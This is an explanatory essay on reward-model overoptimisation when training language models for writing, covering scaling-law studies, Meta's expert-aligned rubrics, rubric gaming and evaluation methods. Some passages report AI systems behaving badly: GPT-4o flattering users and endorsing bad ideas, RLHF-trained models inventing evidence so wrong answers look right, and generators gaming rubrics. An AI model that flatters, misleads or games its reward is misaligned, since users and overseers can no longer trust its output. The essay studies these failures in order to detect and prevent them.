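Finding where real quality starts to fall requires knowing the true quality of outputs at many strengths of optimisation, and collecting human judgements for all of them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised outputs against the smaller models and used the gold model to score the results. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising.

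They measured the strength of optimisation by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised model produces the same outputs as the original with the same probabilities, and grows as the two separate. For best-of-n it is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for the best of 100. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

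where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. If α is 2 and β is 1, the gain reaches its maximum of 2.7 when d is 2.7, falls to about 2 when d is 5 and disappears when d is 7.4. Whatever the constants, the formula puts the point where the whole gain has gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took more divergence from the original model than best-of-n did, both to improve the model and to make it worse. They also found that larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but overoptimised about as much. A developer therefore can't count on a larger model to prevent the damage from a flawed reward.

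Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula described these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models that had changed less during training, relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

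Collecting more labels improves results, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used them to select from up to 8,192 answers per request. The best gain they could reach rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity is 2.5 for 600 comparisons and 3.6 for 300,000, and doubling the larger dataset would add only 0.1. In their theory, the divergence a developer can safely allow also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many labels would allow much less than ten times as much divergence.

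The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But those errors were random, and the gold model's scores were correct by definition. If a gold model gives padded answers higher scores, the experiment will record longer answers as better. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. For prose and design, where raters and judges may share a bias, this kind of experiment can show the shape of the curve but not where a particular reward model stops being useful.

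### Asking fresh experts after optimisation

To find that point, a developer can have the generator answer the same requests before training and at several stages during it, or with n set to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Expert readers who supplied none of the training labels then compare the outputs without knowing which stage or value of n produced each one. If the reward score keeps rising while the experts' preference levels off or reverses, the developer has optimised too far.

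Experts should compare each stage of training with the one before it, as well as with the starting point. Suppose they prefer the generator's stories to its original ones 80% of the time halfway through training and 65% of the time at the end. Comparing only the final version with the original would suggest that training had succeeded, even though the second half made the stories worse. Each comparison also needs enough judgements. If experts prefer the later version 60% of the time, it takes about 200 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

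Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their writing reward model this way. A second model revised each AI draft several times, each time finding weak phrases, proposing edits and combining them into a new paragraph. The researchers then used the reward model to choose among the results. Nine professional writers ranked the drafts and revisions, which responded to fiction, non-fiction and marketing requests. The writers preferred the text with the higher score 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point.

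The abstract describes the 66% as a preference for the selected texts, while the introduction describes it as agreement between the writers and the reward model. If the introduction is right, the figure also covers pairs in which neither text was the one finally selected, so it doesn't exactly measure how much selection improved the writing.

The rise from 66% to 72.2% is encouraging. If selection had been finding texts that the reward model overrated, some of the largest score gaps would have come from its worst errors, and the writers should have agreed with it less on those pairs. But choosing among a few revisions is weak optimisation. The result is only weak evidence about a generator trained for thousands of steps to score highly on the same reward model, because that generator could produce texts unlike any in the selection test.

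### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

Meta has tried to correct a model judge before using it to train a writing model. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged which version was better, seeing every pair in both orders. They chose the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When each section was scored with a rubric produced by a standard method that GPT-5.6 had designed, the AI version scored higher every time.

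Li and colleagues then treated the published section as the better one and revised the rubrics until it scored higher. One language model wrote a rubric for each section from a set of general instructions. Another used the human and AI sections' scores and the worst failures to rewrite those instructions. The data were 52 sections from 13 papers, with five papers held out to check the result. On those five, the AI sections led by 4.2 points at the start, and the human sections led by 2.8 points in the best round. Most of the change came from lower scores for the AI sections rather than higher scores for the human ones.

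The early rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims and results, so they rewarded sections that retold the whole paper and penalised deliberate omissions. The revised rubrics rewarded sections that kept to their purpose and included only selected details. An experienced editor would probably consider this an improvement, whatever caused the change.

Li and colleagues next used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. After the first round, they made a second rubric aimed at the remaining weaknesses, trained on both, and then made a third only for testing. GPT-5.6, which was not the judge in training, gave these scores on a scale where the human sections get 10.

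| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Round-one rubric | Round-two rubric | Round-three rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on round one | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on rounds one and two | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The middle row looks like overoptimisation. The first round of training raised the score on the round-one rubric well above the human level, lowered it on the round-two rubric and left it unchanged on the round-three rubric. Some of the fall from 10.4 to 7.0 was inevitable, because the round-two rubric was designed to find faults in this version of the model. But the unchanged 8.4 suggests that the training taught the model to satisfy the round-one rubric more than it taught it to write well.

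The rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the round-three rubric is the fairest sign of progress, because the model never trained on that rubric. Claude 5.5 Opus also scored 9.6 on it without any of this training. The round-two rubric is a doubtful measure of expert quality in general, because seven of the nine models without this training scored above the human authors on it.

### What the human checks showed

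In a blind test on sections of the researchers' own papers, people preferred the trained model to the untrained Qwen model 16 times to 2. In a similar test where the models continued stories by published authors, people preferred the trained model 19 times to 1. Luck is very unlikely to explain either result. If the judgements were independent, the trained model's true win rate was probably at least 65% on papers and 75% on stories.

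As in the Apple study, the researchers were the judges, and they knew which faults their method was meant to remove. They compared the trained model only with the mid-sized model they started from, not with the human originals or a stronger model. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the Meta researcher Jason Weston announced the work in September, claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem". An improvement over the starting model is far from enough to establish that.

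Training in the fiction experiment also had a side effect. The model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories, and it used about ten times as many semicolons as before. Li and colleagues then added a second reward, computed by a simple program, for matching the human stories' sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation. The average sentence fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The rubric scores therefore did not reflect the doubling in sentence length, which was detectable by counting words per sentence.

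On Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak judge during training. In a separate comparison of judges, Qwen3.5-27B ranked AI stories and articles above the human ones even with the revised rubrics, which suggests that a good rubric doesn't help much if the model applying it doesn't reliably favor better writing.

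### Whether the expert original is better

Meta's method depends on the published text being better than its replacement. When the two AI judges preferred the replacements, Li and colleagues counted this as a failure of the judges, but some of the replacements may have been better. Computer scientists publish papers for their results, and many introductions are hurried. The human tests don't settle this, because nobody compared the originals with the replacements.

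The assumption is stronger for fiction, where Li and colleagues developed the rubrics with books by winners of prizes such as the Pulitzer and the Nobel. But trained readers in the fifty-author experiment came to prefer the AI passages once the models had been fine-tuned, so expert readers do not always choose a skilled writer's text. The human writers in that experiment were imitating other people's styles, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

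A rubric could also come to separate human from machine writing without measuring quality. The revising model had instructions to avoid "superficial tells" but no reliable way to identify them. If human authors use fewer adjectives than models do, a rubric that penalises adjectives will widen the gap between human and machine scores, whether or not the adjectives made the writing worse.

Li and colleagues have one good piece of evidence that the rubrics detect more than human authorship. They sorted papers by the quality of the human writing and compared them with GPT-5.6's versions. Human sections led by 1.39 points in the well-written papers, 0.95 in the middling ones and 0.37 in the poorly written ones. A rubric that only detected human authorship would give human sections about the same lead in all three groups. This evidence depends on the papers being sorted accurately, though, and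 it doesn't show that the rubrics rank two skilled writers correctly.

Editors with no connection to Meta could test the assumption directly by comparing the original sections with the AI ones, without knowing which was which. The developer would then use only the pairs in which most editors preferred the original. This would stop the method from teaching a model to copy an author's weak introduction, but it would cost much more than downloading published papers, and that low cost is the method's main attraction.

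### When people's approval is the reward

Optimising for real people's approval can go wrong in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

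Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on whether people liked an answer at the time. Someone who enjoys being told that their business plan is brilliant will press thumbs-up in training and prefer the new model in the trial. The testers had different evidence because they were paid to notice how a model behaves over many conversations. But their complaint was vague, which makes a complaint easy to overrule when the measured results are good. A developer could decide before the test what it will do if experts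 object but can't say exactly why.

In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, both tasks with right answers. The training used rewards meant to reflect human approval, and people then judged the answers within a few minutes. They approved of more answers after the training, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

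The trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right. They picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers about the passages. Their programs contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for and were harder to read. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, but training favoured answers that people approved of, and people in a hurry can't tell when a convincing answer is wrong.

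Wen and colleagues could detect this only because they had an answer key. If the task had been to write a moving story, the same rise in approval would have looked like success. Some of it might have been success, because stories, unlike programs, are meant partly to please their readers. To find out how much of the rise was real improvement, a developer would need ratings from readers with more time, or from the same readers a week later.

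### Gaming a rubric

Many developers now use rubrics as rewards instead of a single overall preference score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents this as a middle way between rewarding answers that a program can check and relying on preference rankings, which often reflect the quirks of the people who made them.

A generator can satisfy every item in a rubric without producing what the rubric's author had in mind. For example, a rubric for short stories might give one point each for sensory detail, a distinctive voice and an ending that recalls the opening. Early in training, a story that earns all three points is probably a good one. Later, the generator may put a smell in every paragraph, give every narrator the same odd verbal habit and repeat the opening line at the end. These stories would still earn three points, but readers would soon tire of them.

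In September 2026, Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, described a judge's scores rising during training while true quality fell. Its proposed remedy, rubric dropout, is named after dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. The name suggests that the judge sees only some of the criteria at each step. That should make it harder for the model to raise its score with a trick that works on particular criteria, and Scale Labs says the method adds almost no overhead. Rubric dropout can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote, such as one against giving every narrator the same verbal habit.

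Meta's new rubric for each round supplies missing criteria, as long as the judge can recognise the new faults. Li and colleagues also rank models by their lowest score on the three rubrics, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. In an early experiment, they trained the writer and the rubric generator at the same time, each responding to the other. This raised the story score from 2.8 to 6.0, compared with 8.2 from training on a fixed set of instructions. They plan to stop making new rubrics when they can no longer find a gap between the human and AI texts, but there may still be a gap that their judge can't detect. Shaib and colleagues found in 2025 that even capable reasoning models could not reliably identify the passages that editors had marked as slop.

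In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a generator against a reward model until the generator starts to overoptimise. They then stop, ask experts for written feedback on the new outputs, update the reward model and repeat the process. The method is for areas in which experts can judge well but have time to review only a few outputs. Because the experts review new outputs each round, they see what the generator has recently learned to do, including any tricks that didn't exist when they gave their first labels. The results still depend on the experts' judgement, and if they all admire the same flourish, each round will strengthen it.

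### What developers say about writing and design

Li and colleagues argue that existing reinforcement learning methods are good enough to produce superhuman writing, and that the obstacle is the reward. They also argue that a reward model trained on non-experts' rankings can't judge writing better than those raters can. This is too strong as a general rule, and Goldberg's formulas for clinicians' judgements are a counterexample. It is more plausible for biases that the raters share, which are the errors that optimisation exploits.

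Design companies are trying to turn parts of taste into things a program can check. In the talk *Ending AI Slop*, Castello Branco (2026), founder of the start-up Taste Labs, describes breaking one company's brand into measurable attributes and using them as training tasks. A program can check whether a page uses the brand's colours and typefaces, so a generator can't earn that part of the reward by pleasing a judge. A page could still follow every measurable rule and be dull. For qualities that a program can't measure, Castello Branco recommends preference data from carefully chosen experts, with people checking its quality. Taste Labs works in this market, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the failures of model judges give some independent support for it.

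Castello Branco also wants training to preserve legitimate differences in taste, and discusses mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer to many different requests. Comparing outputs two at a time can miss this, as it can miss overused phrases. If a reward model scores cream backgrounds and large serif headings slightly higher, a generator trained on those scores may use them for a bakery, a law firm and a punk band. Viewing the pages for 20 different clients side by side would quickly reveal the problem. A developer could have the experts who compare the pairs do this at every stage of training.
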